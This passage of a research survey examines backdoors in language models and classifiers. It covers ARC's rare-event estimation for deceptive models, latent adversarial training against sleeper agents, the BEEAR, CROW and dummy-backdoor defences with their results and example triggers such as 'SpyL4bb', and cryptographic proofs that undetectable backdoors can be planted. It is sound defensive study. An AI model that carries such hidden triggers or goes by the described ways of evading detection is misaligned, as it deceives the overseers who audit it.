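| Recombine two parts of the activations | Activation extrapolation | Worse than both kinds of importance sampling |
| Fit a bell curve to the score gap | Activation extrapolation | Barely better than one fixed guess for every token |

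The ranking is an average, and performance varied considerably between kinds of text. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the recombination method's estimate can be biased, because two parts of the activations can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Some of the artificial samples are then combinations that the model would never produce.

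ARC is nevertheless more interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find real examples of the failure. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, so it can't deal with inputs that nobody can produce.

Extrapolation might make it possible to estimate how likely a model is to misbehave, even when no one can find an input that triggers the misbehaviour. ARC's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled summary 256 bits long. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy. The output behaves as if it were random, so the probability is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. ARC's research follows the general principle that average loss should be estimated from the model's mechanism, not assumed to be low because the loss was low on 100 random inputs.

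These experiments were much simpler than the problem that motivated them. The tokens in each random text were independent, unlike those in normal writing. The behaviour was a single output token, which a developer could block with a filter, whereas a harmful plan would involve long outputs and actions in the world.

A better estimation method would also need the right distribution of inputs. Suppose testers give the RSA-2048 model random 1,024-bit numbers, which are about the size of the factors. The chance that a given number is a factor is around 10⁻³⁰⁸. A method that took account of the model's check could show that this probability is above zero, which would distinguish the model from a harmless one. But that number is useless as a measure of the danger in deployment, which depends on whether someone publishes the factors.

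ARC accepts that its estimates would miss some deceptive models, because the testers' distribution may give almost no weight to a future opportunity to cause harm that the model knows about and the testers don't. ARC hopes to include whatever the model knows about its future inputs in the estimate. This would require extracting knowledge that the model has no reason to share, as in ARC's example of the diamond and the cameras.

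## Does perturbing a language model's internal activations remove backdoors with unknown triggers?

Training a language model to behave well while an adversary alters its internal activations has weakened several planted backdoors with triggers unknown to the defender, but it has sometimes made a backdoor stronger. It works much better when the defender knows roughly what the hidden behaviour is. The main tests cover only models with fewer than ten billion parameters. In 2026, researchers tried planting a second backdoor and then removing it. This approach outperformed a closely related method in a direct comparison and has worked on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

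### A switch inside the model

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposed the method as a practical form of relaxed adversarial training, with deceptive models in mind. An adversary changes some of the model's activations partway through processing an ordinary input, so it doesn't need to find an input that makes the model misbehave. Training then adjusts the model to behave well despite these changes.

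The model with the factors of RSA-2048 as its trigger shows why perturbing activations could help. Suppose one neuron has the value 1 when the numbers in the input multiply to RSA-2048, and 0 otherwise. Later layers multiply this value by ten and add it to the score for a harmful answer, which normally trails the harmless answer by 6. Someone searching through inputs gets a 0 for every wrong guess, so no guess looks better than another. Someone who can alter activations only has to raise the neuron to 0.7, which adds 7 to the harmful score, and can use the gradient to find the direction of that change. Training then reduces the multiplier below 6, so the harmless answer still wins if the real factors later appear in the input and set the neuron to 1.

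Real networks rarely keep such a decision in one neuron, so the adversary usually alters a whole layer. Call the part of the network up to that layer f and the rest g, so that an input x leads to the output g(f(x)). Instead of adding δ to x, Casper and colleagues add it to the activations:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( g( f(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), yᵢ )

As with small image triggers, a model that withstands every perturbation in the set will also withstand any trigger that shifts the activations at the chosen layer by no more than ε. But nobody can measure that shift without the trigger. The argument is even less rigorous for text, because a trigger usually adds tokens as well as changing the activations at existing ones. The set also includes activations that no input could produce, and learning to resist them may reduce the model's ordinary performance.

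Unless the adversary's changes to the activations are limited, it can always force the bad output. If the goal is a model that never writes the word "kill", an unrestricted adversary can push the final layer straight towards that word, and training against this teaches the model nothing useful. Jermyn suggested barring the adversary from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. Casper and colleagues capped the overall size of the perturbation at ε and kept every activation within the range of the unperturbed activations in the same batch. In language models, they perturbed a fairly early layer. They found that the method was sensitive to the choice of layer, and they had no principled way to choose ε, because it is hard to say what a perturbation of a given size means inside a network.

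Jermyn did not expect the method to fix a model that was already robustly deceptive, because such a model might have scrambled its internals so thoroughly that the adversary could not find a way to trigger the deception. Training would have to begin before the model became deceptive. One reader of the post asked whether the training might push a model to scramble its internals. Another replied that the model would generally have to know and control its own activations, which is possible but difficult.

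### Attacks with no particular target

The formula above describes an untargeted attack, which uses any change that raises the loss. Casper and colleagues tested it by planting backdoors in an image classifier, a text classifier and a chat model, then training each model further on clean data while perturbing its activations. They repeated this with ordinary adversarial training and with random changes to the activations.

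The researchers varied the budget and the stopping time, kept each method's best combinations of clean performance and resistance to the triggers, and measured the area under the resulting curve. The percentages in the table show how much more latent adversarial training improved this area than ordinary adversarial training did.

| Model | Planted backdoors | Result for latent adversarial training |
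|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | Four, each triggered by a patch of 64 × 64 pixels | 68% greater improvement |
| The same network | Four, each triggered by a natural feature already present in some photographs | 1.5% greater improvement |
| DeBERTa, Redwood's injury data | Eight mislabelled passages, each copied 250 times | 1.0% greater improvement |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Anthropic's chat data | Eight keywords, each followed by a nonsense string | Better than ordinary adversarial training |
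| Llama-2-7B-chat, BeaverTails data | The same eight | Worse than ordinary adversarial training |

The 68% figure compares areas, so it doesn't mean that the patches stopped working on 68% of images, but it is still a large gain. The other two percentages are tiny. The text figure also comes from an unusual backdoor whose trigger is an entire passage, so the test really measures whether the classifier forgets eight wrong labels it has memorised.

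The comparison on text is also narrower than it sounds, because Casper and colleagues' version of ordinary adversarial training perturbed the word embeddings rather than searching for damaging words. The embeddings are already the network's first internal representation, so the text classifier results compare perturbing them with perturbing the third of 24 layers. It isn't surprising that the two gave similar results.

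With the chat model, changing only the surrounding data reversed the ranking of the two methods. Some runs even strengthened the backdoors, although no training example contained a trigger. This happened with latent, embedding and random perturbations at certain settings and stopping times, so the adversarial search can't be the whole explanation. The researchers detected the change by testing the triggers they had planted. A defender without the trigger would have no direct way to notice it.

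### Attacks aimed at a known kind of harm

A defender may not know the trigger but may have a good idea of what the attacker wants. Sheshadri and colleagues use this knowledge to aim the perturbation. Their adversary looks for the change that makes an undesirable answer ỹ most likely:

δᵢ* = argmin over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g( f(xᵢ) + δ ), ỹᵢ )

The model then trains to give the desirable answer yᵢ despite that change:

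min over θ of Σᵢ L( g( f(xᵢ) + δᵢ* ), yᵢ )

An untargeted adversary might succeed by making the model write gibberish, and training against that may do little to remove a backdoor that produces fluent instructions for a crime. A targeted adversary has to push the model towards the harmful answer itself, so it is more likely to use the same internal mechanism as the trigger. In separate tests against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), untargeted training worked about as well as targeted training against some attacks and much worse against others.

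Sheshadri and colleagues used five language models, each with a keyword trigger planted by other researchers. When the keyword appeared in a prompt, the model would help with harmful requests. To try to remove the backdoors, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer one over the other. An adversary perturbed the activations in layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to make the model prefer the harmful answer, while training taught it to prefer the harmless one despite the perturbations. The perturbations applied only to prompt tokens and had a separate size limit in each layer.

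A separate model then scored the answers, with higher rewards for safer ones. The table covers four of the five backdoors.

| Trigger | Triggered, before repair | Triggered, DPO alone | Triggered, DPO with latent attacks | No trigger, DPO with latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
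| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |

The fifth trigger was "CalatheaOrnata". DPO alone made this backdoor stronger, leaving a reward of −12.71 on triggered prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried adding a red team's rough reconstructions of the triggers to the training prompts. The CalatheaOrnata model's reward was still −12.74 after DPO alone, but 2.43 after DPO with latent attacks. Latent attacks lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge by less than one percentage point.

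These are large improvements, and the method achieved them without knowing the trigger. But if it had removed the backdoors completely, the last two columns of the table would match, and they don't. The gap is between one and two points for three of the triggers. "ILoveAppleJuice" still lowered the reward by almost four points after the repair, so it is hard to accept the paper's description of the method as very successful in all cases.

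### Is the sleeper-agent problem solved?

Sheshadri and colleagues go further and suggest that latent adversarial training solves the "sleeper agent" problem. The name comes from language models that other researchers had trained to behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Ordinary adversarial training had strengthened the backdoor in those models. The experiments don't support so broad a claim, mainly because Sheshadri and colleagues did not test those models.

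Their five triggers were fixed strings, most of them a word or a short phrase run together. A year is a different kind of trigger, because many sentences can convey it and the model has to infer it. It might still produce a compact signal inside the network, much like the neuron in the RSA-2048 example, and a latent attack could then find that signal. Testing a fixed string such as "SpyL4bb" doesn't show whether a year produces such a signal.

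The defender also knew that the hidden behaviour was compliance with harmful requests, and had a dataset of harmful answers for the adversary to target. These answers did not come from the backdoored models, so the defender did not need to have seen the backdoor in action. But if the attacker had instead taught the model to insert security flaws into code, targeting harmful chat answers would steer the adversary towards the wrong behaviour. With deceptive alignment, nobody chooses the behaviour in advance, and it might be hard to describe even roughly.

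All the models had fewer than ten billion parameters, and the researchers found that the results were sensitive to the choice of dataset, layers and perturbation size. Latent training may also have side effects. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* that the untargeted form concentrated Llama-2-7B's refusals in two directions of its activations, which could help an attacker with access to the model disable those refusals.

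Preference training alone failed on most of these backdoors, and adding the latent adversary changed the outcome on all five. The result is still good evidence about keyword backdoors in small chat models when the defender can describe the harm.

### One shared perturbation, or smoother layers

Sheshadri and colleagues class BEEAR, a closely related method from 2024, as targeted latent adversarial training. Like I-BAU for images, BEEAR looks for a single perturbation δ, here one that would push the model into the unwanted behaviour on many prompts. It alternates between improving δ and training the model to answer safely with δ in place.

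*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) ran BEEAR with δ at the tenth layer and the word "Sure" as its target, because a model that begins an answer to a harmful request with "Sure" usually goes on to comply. The right target is less obvious for a backdoor that makes the model slightly biased or subtly wrong.

Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *CROW*, avoid choosing a target. They noticed that a model's activations usually change smoothly from one layer to the next, but that a trigger makes them jump in a backdoored model. Their loss measures the jumps:

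L_cons = average over layers and tokens of [ 1 − cos(H_l, H_{l−1}) ]

H_l is the activation vector for a token at layer l, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. An adversary takes one gradient step on the word embeddings, in the direction that makes the jumps larger. The model then trains on

L_total = L_LM + α · L_cons(perturbed embeddings)

where L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss on clean text. The repair needs 100 clean examples and took less than four minutes per model.

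The reasoning is that a trigger's effect grows as it passes through the layers. If each of 32 layers enlarges a disturbance by 10%, it ends up about 21 times its original size (1.1³² ≈ 21). If training keeps the growth near zero, the disturbance stays about its original size. This assumes the disturbance starts small, which seems doubtful for a trigger that inserts whole new words.

Min and colleagues tested CROW against five backdoor attacks for each of two behaviours, giving negative answers and refusing ordinary requests. On Llama-2-13B, CROW cut the average attack success rate from 57.23% to 2.08% for negative answers and from 90.12% to 7.00% for refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of clean examples left the rates at 30.31% and 62.97%. For a backdoor that made CodeLlama-7B insert code into the programs it wrote, CROW cut the success rate from 63.41% to 0.87%.

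Min and colleagues report that CROW consistently brings attack success below 5%, but some of their results are higher. A trigger made of several parts still caused refusals 25.00% of the time on Llama-2-13B. On the 7B model, a simple inserted trigger worked 19.63% of the time until they raised α by 1, which brought it below 3%. A real defender couldn't have used the attack success rate to tell that α was too low, because measuring it requires the trigger. They also did not test an attacker who takes the smoothing of layers into account when planting a backdoor.

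### Planting a backdoor to remove another

If different backdoors share machinery inside a model, a defender could disable an unknown one by working on a backdoor whose trigger they chose themselves. Iwahana and colleagues first looked for signs of shared machinery. For each trigger t, they computed the average change it causes in the activations at a layer:

TAC(t) = average over prompts x of [ h(x with t) − h(x) ]

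The backdoors in the main tests all made a model answer harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type changed the activations in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a Shakespearean style, the similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8.

The two triggers could change the activations in similar ways only because the model is about to write similar harmful answers. To check, the researchers found 16 prompts on which a jailbreak produced nearly the same answers as the triggers. The jailbreak's effect on the activations was less similar to the triggers' effects than those were to each other, so similar answers don't fully explain the resemblance. The test is sensible, but the sample is small.

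The defender first plants a dummy backdoor by training the suspect model to answer 200 harmful requests that contain the made-up word "BadMagic" and to refuse 200 harmful requests without it. The defender then trains the model to refuse 200 requests that contain "BadMagic". The two steps took less than nine minutes in total on one graphics card.

The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B for an unknown backdoor that was already in the model.

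| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of letters | 83.84% | 57.58% | 75.76% | 8.08% | 1.01% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 90.91% | 58.59% | 7.07% |
| Sentence structure | 77.78% | 24.24% | 76.77% | 16.16% | 2.02% |

The column for fine-tuning on refusals is a control, because the second step of the defence also teaches the model to refuse, which alone might have weakened the unknown backdoor. This fine-tuning accounts for part of the effect on the sentence-structure trigger, but very little of the effect on the Shakespearean-style trigger.

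Iwahana and colleagues did not test Sheshadri and colleagues' latent adversarial training method, so BEEAR is the closest comparison here. BEEAR worked fairly well against the random-string trigger, but it reduced the model's helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. With the dummy backdoor, the score was 5.44.

CROW performed worse here than in Min and colleagues' own paper. Iwahana and colleagues trained CROW at a tenth of the original learning rate and against a different behaviour, and either change could explain the gap. They also left most settings at their defaults, so careful tuning might improve both rival defences. Each figure comes from one run on 99 prompts, so 1.01% represents one answer.

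The results suggest that the triggers' appearance plays some part in the defence's success. Before it was trained on "BadMagic", the model with the random-string backdoor already answered 33.33% of harmful requests containing that word, against 5.05% of those without it. It had apparently learned to react to strange words in general, so teaching it to ignore one could protect it against another without any deeper shared mechanism. This can't be the main reason the defence also worked on the models with style and sentence-structure backdoors, because they hardly reacted to "BadMagic" beforehand.

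Some side effects varied by model. On Mistral-7B, removing the dummy backdoor left the attack success rate at or below 1.01% for all three triggers, but the helpfulness score dropped by about half a point.

The defender has to know what behaviour the attacker's backdoor causes. Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor that made models begin their answers with "You are stupid", then tested whether removing it also removed an unknown backdoor that made them answer harmful requests. The unknown backdoor still worked 61.62% of the time on Llama, 48.48% on Qwen and 83.84% on Mistral. They suggest planting several dummies for different behaviours, but a language model can misbehave in an unlimited number of ways.

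### When removing one backdoor removes others

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that protection can spread between some behaviours that look quite different. They planted eight backdoors in the same model, each with a trigger of three rare words. Two switched the text to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed phrase, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to continue normally after its trigger, and checked the other seven.

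On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed letter case also removed the French one. Training on clean text with no triggers did not remove it. But removing the fixed-phrase backdoor "BOB" left the French backdoor almost intact, and removing backdoors of other kinds left both fixed-phrase backdoors working nearly every time.

This may help explain the failure that Iwahana and colleagues reported. Their dummy, "You are stupid", is also a fixed phrase, so it might have been an unusually poor choice. A dummy that changed the tone of whole answers, for example, might have worked better against the harmful-request backdoor, though nobody seems to have tried it.

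To explain which removals spread, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each one moved the activations in every part of the network when a given trigger was present. They write d_i for this list of distances after removal i, and compare two removals by

CASD(i, j) = Σ over components of | d_i − d_j |

Removing one backdoor usually disabled another once it moved the model's activations close enough to as far as removing the other backdoor directly did. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between the difference in these distances and the remaining attack success averaged 0.93. The difference explains less than this high correlation might lead one to think, because it ignores the direction in which activations moved. Also, once a trigger stops working for any reason, the activations will probably look much as they do after its direct removal. A defender can't use this measure to check for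 an unknown backdoor, because computing it requires the trigger.

Bouger and colleagues propose a kind of vaccination, in which developers plant their own backdoors and later remove them so that the attacker's are removed too. The test closest to this use took models called Gaperon, which had French and German backdoors from their original training, and added other backdoors afterwards. Removing the added backdoor that switched text to lower case also weakened the two older ones, so the method can work against backdoors planted at an earlier stage of training.

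All eight triggers were three odd words in a row, so the models might have learned only to ignore that pattern. Iwahana and colleagues' results on style and sentence-structure triggers make this less worrying for harmful requests, but it remains possible for the other behaviours.

### Methods that need the trigger

Two other recent repairs also work on internal activations, but they begin with the trigger. One is trigger-invariant contrastive unlearning, with which Chapagain and colleagues train a text classifier to respond in the same way with and without the trigger. It minimises

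L = L_clean + L_pred + 0.1 · L_rep + 0.05 · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

L_clean is the ordinary loss on clean text, while L_pred and L_rep penalise the changes that the trigger causes in the probabilities and the internal representations. The last term keeps the parameters θ close to their original values θ₀. In one test on Qwen2-7B, removing this term raised the share of triggered texts that the model assigned to the attacker's class from 9.33% to 40.93%.

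Chapagain and colleagues look for the trigger by searching the training data for small, tight clusters of similar texts and extracting the words, phrases or sentence structures that are unusually common in them. The defender therefore needs the poisoned dataset, which someone who downloads a finished model won't have. The paper doesn't report how accurately this step identified the poisoned texts.

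The main test compares the defended model's accuracy on triggered texts with that of a model trained only on clean data. This is a fair standard because rewriting a text into a strange sentence structure makes it harder for any classifier to label. The new method came closer to the clean model than the best rival did in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. On Llama-2-7B with film reviews and a sentence-structure trigger, its accuracy was within 0.36 percentage points of the clean model's, while the best rival's was 12.10 points away.

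It had a lower attack success rate than the rival in only 17 of the 45 cases. In that same film-review test, the model put 19.96% of triggered texts in the attacker's class after this method, compared with 5.96% after the rival. The method seems better at restoring correct answers overall than at blocking the attacker's answer. All the tests used text classification and compared the method with other unlearning methods, so they don't show how it compares with latent adversarial training.

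Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, edit the model's weights directly, without further training. They estimate a backdoor direction b by comparing average activations with and without the trigger, then change the weights so that the outputs of the edited layers have no component along b. The obvious way of doing this makes the model less safe, because b overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests.

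A small example shows the problem and their solution. Suppose activations have only two numbers, the refusal direction is (1, 0), the backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8), and a layer writes the vector (2, 1). Its component along the backdoor direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting this component directly leaves (0.8, −0.6). The backdoor signal has gone, but the refusal signal has dropped from 2 to 0.8. Kim and colleagues subtract only along u, the part of b at right angles to the refusal directions:

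W′ = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

Here u is (0, 0.8), and the result is (2, −1.5). Its backdoor component is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, and its refusal component is still 2. In practice, the method protects four refusal directions and corrects for small errors as it moves up through the layers.

The paper reports that its defence had the lowest average attack success rate of those it compares, including 0% for backdoors that insert code, and changed the model's ordinary output the least. But the method assumes that the defender already has the trigger, so it can deal with an unknown backdoor only after another tool has recovered the trigger.

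### Larger models

Very few of these experiments involve models with more than eight billion parameters. Casper and colleagues' largest model had seven billion, and Sheshadri and colleagues' models all had fewer than ten billion. Min and colleagues repaired models with 13 billion, and the results were about as good as on smaller models, except for the multi-part trigger.

Iwahana and colleagues tested the largest models, Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Attack success fell from between 70% and 91% to at most 3.03%, and helpfulness scores rose slightly. In these tests the defender controlled the original training and mixed the dummy examples in with the poisoned data, so both backdoors formed together. Someone who receives a 32-billion-parameter model already trained would have to add the dummy backdoor afterwards, and the paper reports results for doing so only on models with seven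 or eight billion parameters.

Attackers may not face the same difficulty with larger models. Bouger and colleagues cite evidence that planting a backdoor takes a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, regardless of model size.

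## Can a defender always prevent, find or remove a backdoor in principle?

No. An attacker who chooses a model's weights, or just the random numbers used to train it, can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find, as long as certain cryptographic problems are hard. A defender is better off if the attacker can only poison data, or if the correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule. Most of the proofs are for models much simpler than the ones people use.

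### Preventing a backdoor

A backdoored classifier must classify ordinary inputs correctly and give the attacker's answer on triggered ones. It can do both only if learning the ordinary task leaves it some freedom, which Manoj and Blum (2021) call memorisation capacity in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*.

They consider a task with two classes and a family of classifiers H, one of which, h*, is always right. The attacker takes examples of one class, adds a trigger that doesn't change their true class, and labels them as the other class. The learner then picks a classifier from H that matches every label in the training data.

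Memorisation capacity counts how many arbitrary extra rules a classifier can learn without making mistakes on ordinary data. Formally, it is the largest number k of non-overlapping sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k such that, for every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k, H contains a classifier ĥ with

ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and P( ĥ(x) = h*(x) ) = 1 on ordinary data

Manoj and Blum prove that an attack exists if this capacity, counted over sets of triggered inputs, is at least one, and that no attack can succeed if it is zero.

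Suppose a linear classifier classifies images of 784 pixels, and 100 pixels near the border are always black. Ordinary images give no information about the weights on those pixels, so the attacker can use one of them as a trigger. In general, if the data occupy s of d dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s, which is 100 here. With enough spare dimensions, even a random pattern will usually work, so the attacker doesn't need to know the data.

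The capacity is zero for a linear classifier whose boundary must pass through the origin, if ordinary data fill a disc around the origin. Tilting the boundary even slightly misclassifies the ordinary data in a thin wedge of the disc.

Large neural networks can fit even random labels, so they probably have spare capacity. Adversarial training reduces this by requiring the classifier to give the same prediction throughout the perturbation set. Manoj and Blum prove that if a learner knows the set of possible triggers, has enough data and can minimise the worst-case error, then either the resulting classifier resists the trigger, or the worst-case error stays high and the learner can tell that someone has corrupted the data.

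They tried this on MNIST. They drew a faint "X" in the top-left corner of some digits, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and labelled those digits as the target class. They then trained a small network either normally or on PGD adversarial examples with the same limit of 0.3. The table shows the results when the target was the digit 0.

| Poisoned share | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Worst-case training error, adversarial training | Clean test error, adversarial training |
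|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 24% | 3% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 41% | 6% |

After adversarial training, the backdoor succeeded at most 6% of the time for each of the ten target digits. The network's error rate on the unaltered training set was close to the percentage of poisoned digits plus two or three points. Apparently, the network gave nearly all the poisoned digits their true labels, which count as errors because they don't match the labels in the training set.

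Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training strengthened a backdoor on MNIST, which seems to contradict this, but their poisoned images had correct labels. A triggered 0 labelled "0" doesn't conflict with the clean images the way a faintly triggered 7 labelled "0" conflicts with the clean 7s, so the network can learn the trigger as one more sign of a 0.

Manoj and Blum's defence needs both false labels and a trigger inside the budget. False labels alone weren't enough for Zhao and Wressnegger's patched images, where the patch was far outside the budget and the backdoor survived adversarial training.

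High training error is also a useful warning only if the defender knows what error to expect from clean data. Adversarially trained networks make many more worst-case errors on CIFAR-10 even without poison, so a few extra percentage points caused by poison would be hard to notice.

Manoj and Blum also prove that, if a small enough share of the training data is poisoned, filtering out the poison and learning a robust classifier are nearly equivalent problems. A defender with an algorithm for one can build an algorithm for the other. So a defender can't expect adversarial training to avoid the problem of telling poisoned examples from clean ones.

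### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a loan classifier. The company could secretly sell applicants small changes that guarantee approval, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested.

The company can build this backdoor with a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Like the RSA-2048 trigger, the signature is much easier to check than to create. The company makes the model check for a valid signature hidden in small details of the input and change its answer if it finds one.

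Goldwasser and colleagues prove that someone who can only query the backdoored model can't efficiently find even one input on which it differs from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. A PGD search would have to forge a digital signature to find a triggered input, so adversarial training would almost certainly never include one. They also show that backdoors of this type can survive further gradient descent, so fine-tuning the finished model may not remove them.

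Someone who can read the weights might notice the signature check. A different construction, for simple networks built from random features, hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure but chooses the "random" numbers so that they contain a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern is as hard as solving certain problems on lattices (grids of points in many dimensions) in one version, and as hard as finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a large random graph in another.

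This matters to anyone who buys a model that the seller describes as adversarially trained. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in one of these classifiers, every input to it would have an adversarial example, yet no efficient test could distinguish the backdoored classifier from a robust one.

The proof requires the attacker to control the random numbers, so it doesn't show that adversarial training fails when the defender runs it. A buyer could supply those numbers and demand proof that the seller followed the procedure. But producing that proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and it is much less useful if the seller also designs the procedure.

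The 2022 constructions have other limits. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the construction that withstands inspection of the weights covers only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently do better than the key holder at making adversarial examples, so the hidden backdoor gives its owner no special power.

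Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction fixes this for some deep networks. The first layer must be a frozen random matrix that compresses the input values into fewer numbers. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The attacker chooses the first layer together with a secret change z, so that any input x and x + z produce almost the same output. This could hide a large change from a detector, whereas the loan backdoor makes a small change alter the answer.

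The honest and backdoored models differ statistically by at most about √(m/n), and the attacker's advantage in making such pairs grows roughly as 2^(n/m). With n = 10,000 and m = 100, and ignoring smaller factors, the bound on the difference is 0.1 and the advantage is 2¹⁰⁰. Even a defender with unlimited computing power could therefore do only slightly better than guessing whether a model has the backdoor. The proof uses cryptographic assumptions only to show that other people can't efficiently find pairs as good as the attacker's.

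An honest developer can use the same construction as a watermark. They can prove they trained the model by revealing z, and anyone can check this by running the model on two inputs, 0 and z. A defence that removed every such backdoor would also destroy this evidence of ownership.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Finding a backdoor may be easier when the trigger is in front of the defender. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

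1. The attacker, who knows the detection method, chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an honest function f from a class F.
2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must say which.

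The trigger x* has to be random and chosen after f. Otherwise the attacker could choose an f that already has an odd exception at x* and produce f* by removing it, and the defender could not tell which function had the backdoor.

With unlimited computation, the answer depends on the class's VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. For straight lines dividing points in a plane, it is three. The highest probability with which a defender can guarantee winning is

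max( 1/2, 1 − Θ( VC(F) · ε ) )

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

The defence relearns the function from small samples of the suspect model's answers, which is a form of distillation. The function learned from each sample gives a prediction for the current input, and the defender rejects the input if most predictions differ from the suspect model's answer. The samples have to be small so that most of them contain no altered inputs.

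For example, if ε is one in a million, a sample of about 200,000 has at most a one-in-five chance of containing an altered input. If the VC dimension is 1,000, the defence then fails at most about 1.5% of the time. But a neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of parameters. When there are billions of parameters, the guarantee covers only extremely rare exceptions.

This method generally takes exponential time, though a fast version exists for any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Christiano and colleagues prove that no fast defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which are programs made of logic gates. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that programs can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that nobody can efficiently tell which of several equivalent programs the result came from.

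In the proof, the honest function uses a secret key to produce random-looking yes-or-no answers. The attacker alters the key so that it no longer reveals the answer at x*, hard-codes the opposite answer for x*, and obfuscates the resulting function. No efficient detector can then do noticeably better than random guessing.

So no efficient search can reliably extract the trigger from such a circuit. If one could, a detector could run it and check whether the result matched the incoming input. Adversarial training would miss the trigger even if the perturbation set included it.

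Detection is much easier for small decision trees. A leaf that takes 30 yes-or-no questions to reach receives only about one random input in a billion. An attacker who wants to change the answer on a tiny share of inputs needs a trigger that reaches a very deep leaf in the original tree or the altered one. Original trees rarely send random inputs that deep, so the detector flags any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf. The check takes a single run of the tree, but the proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

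Like mechanistic anomaly detection, the method examines how the model reached its answer. The simplest version of this approach fails for logical formulas. Christiano and colleagues give a formula with one hidden exception in which every gate receives each possible combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so no single gate behaves unusually on the trigger.

### Does ordinary training produce such backdoors?

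In the impossibility proof, the attacker writes the function directly. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuit, though a trained network could be hard to understand in a looser sense. A real defender may also have the training data and a record of the training process. In the proof, anyone with the original key could easily find the trigger.

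Their learning-based defences may not carry over to deceptive alignment either, because relearning the model might reproduce the deception that learning created.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data can't achieve cryptographic secrecy. The attacker can plant a backdoor this way only if training can learn the rule that separates triggered inputs from others. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can then run the same training and learn the same rule.

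Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy case, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacked models sorted 86% to 94% of new sequences correctly, and the defender's models sorted 85% to 93% correctly. In the hard case, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacked models and the defender's models both sorted about 50% of new sequences correctly, although the attacked models had memorised most of their training examples.

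The proof assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggered and ordinary inputs, which a defender facing an unknown trigger lacks. Kaneko also tried to get examples by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers. This worked when the trigger needed up to eight particular strings to appear together, but failed in most runs with ten. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit weights, tamper with the random numbers or optimise the poisoned inputs themselves.

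### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to remove a backdoor even if it is undetectable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

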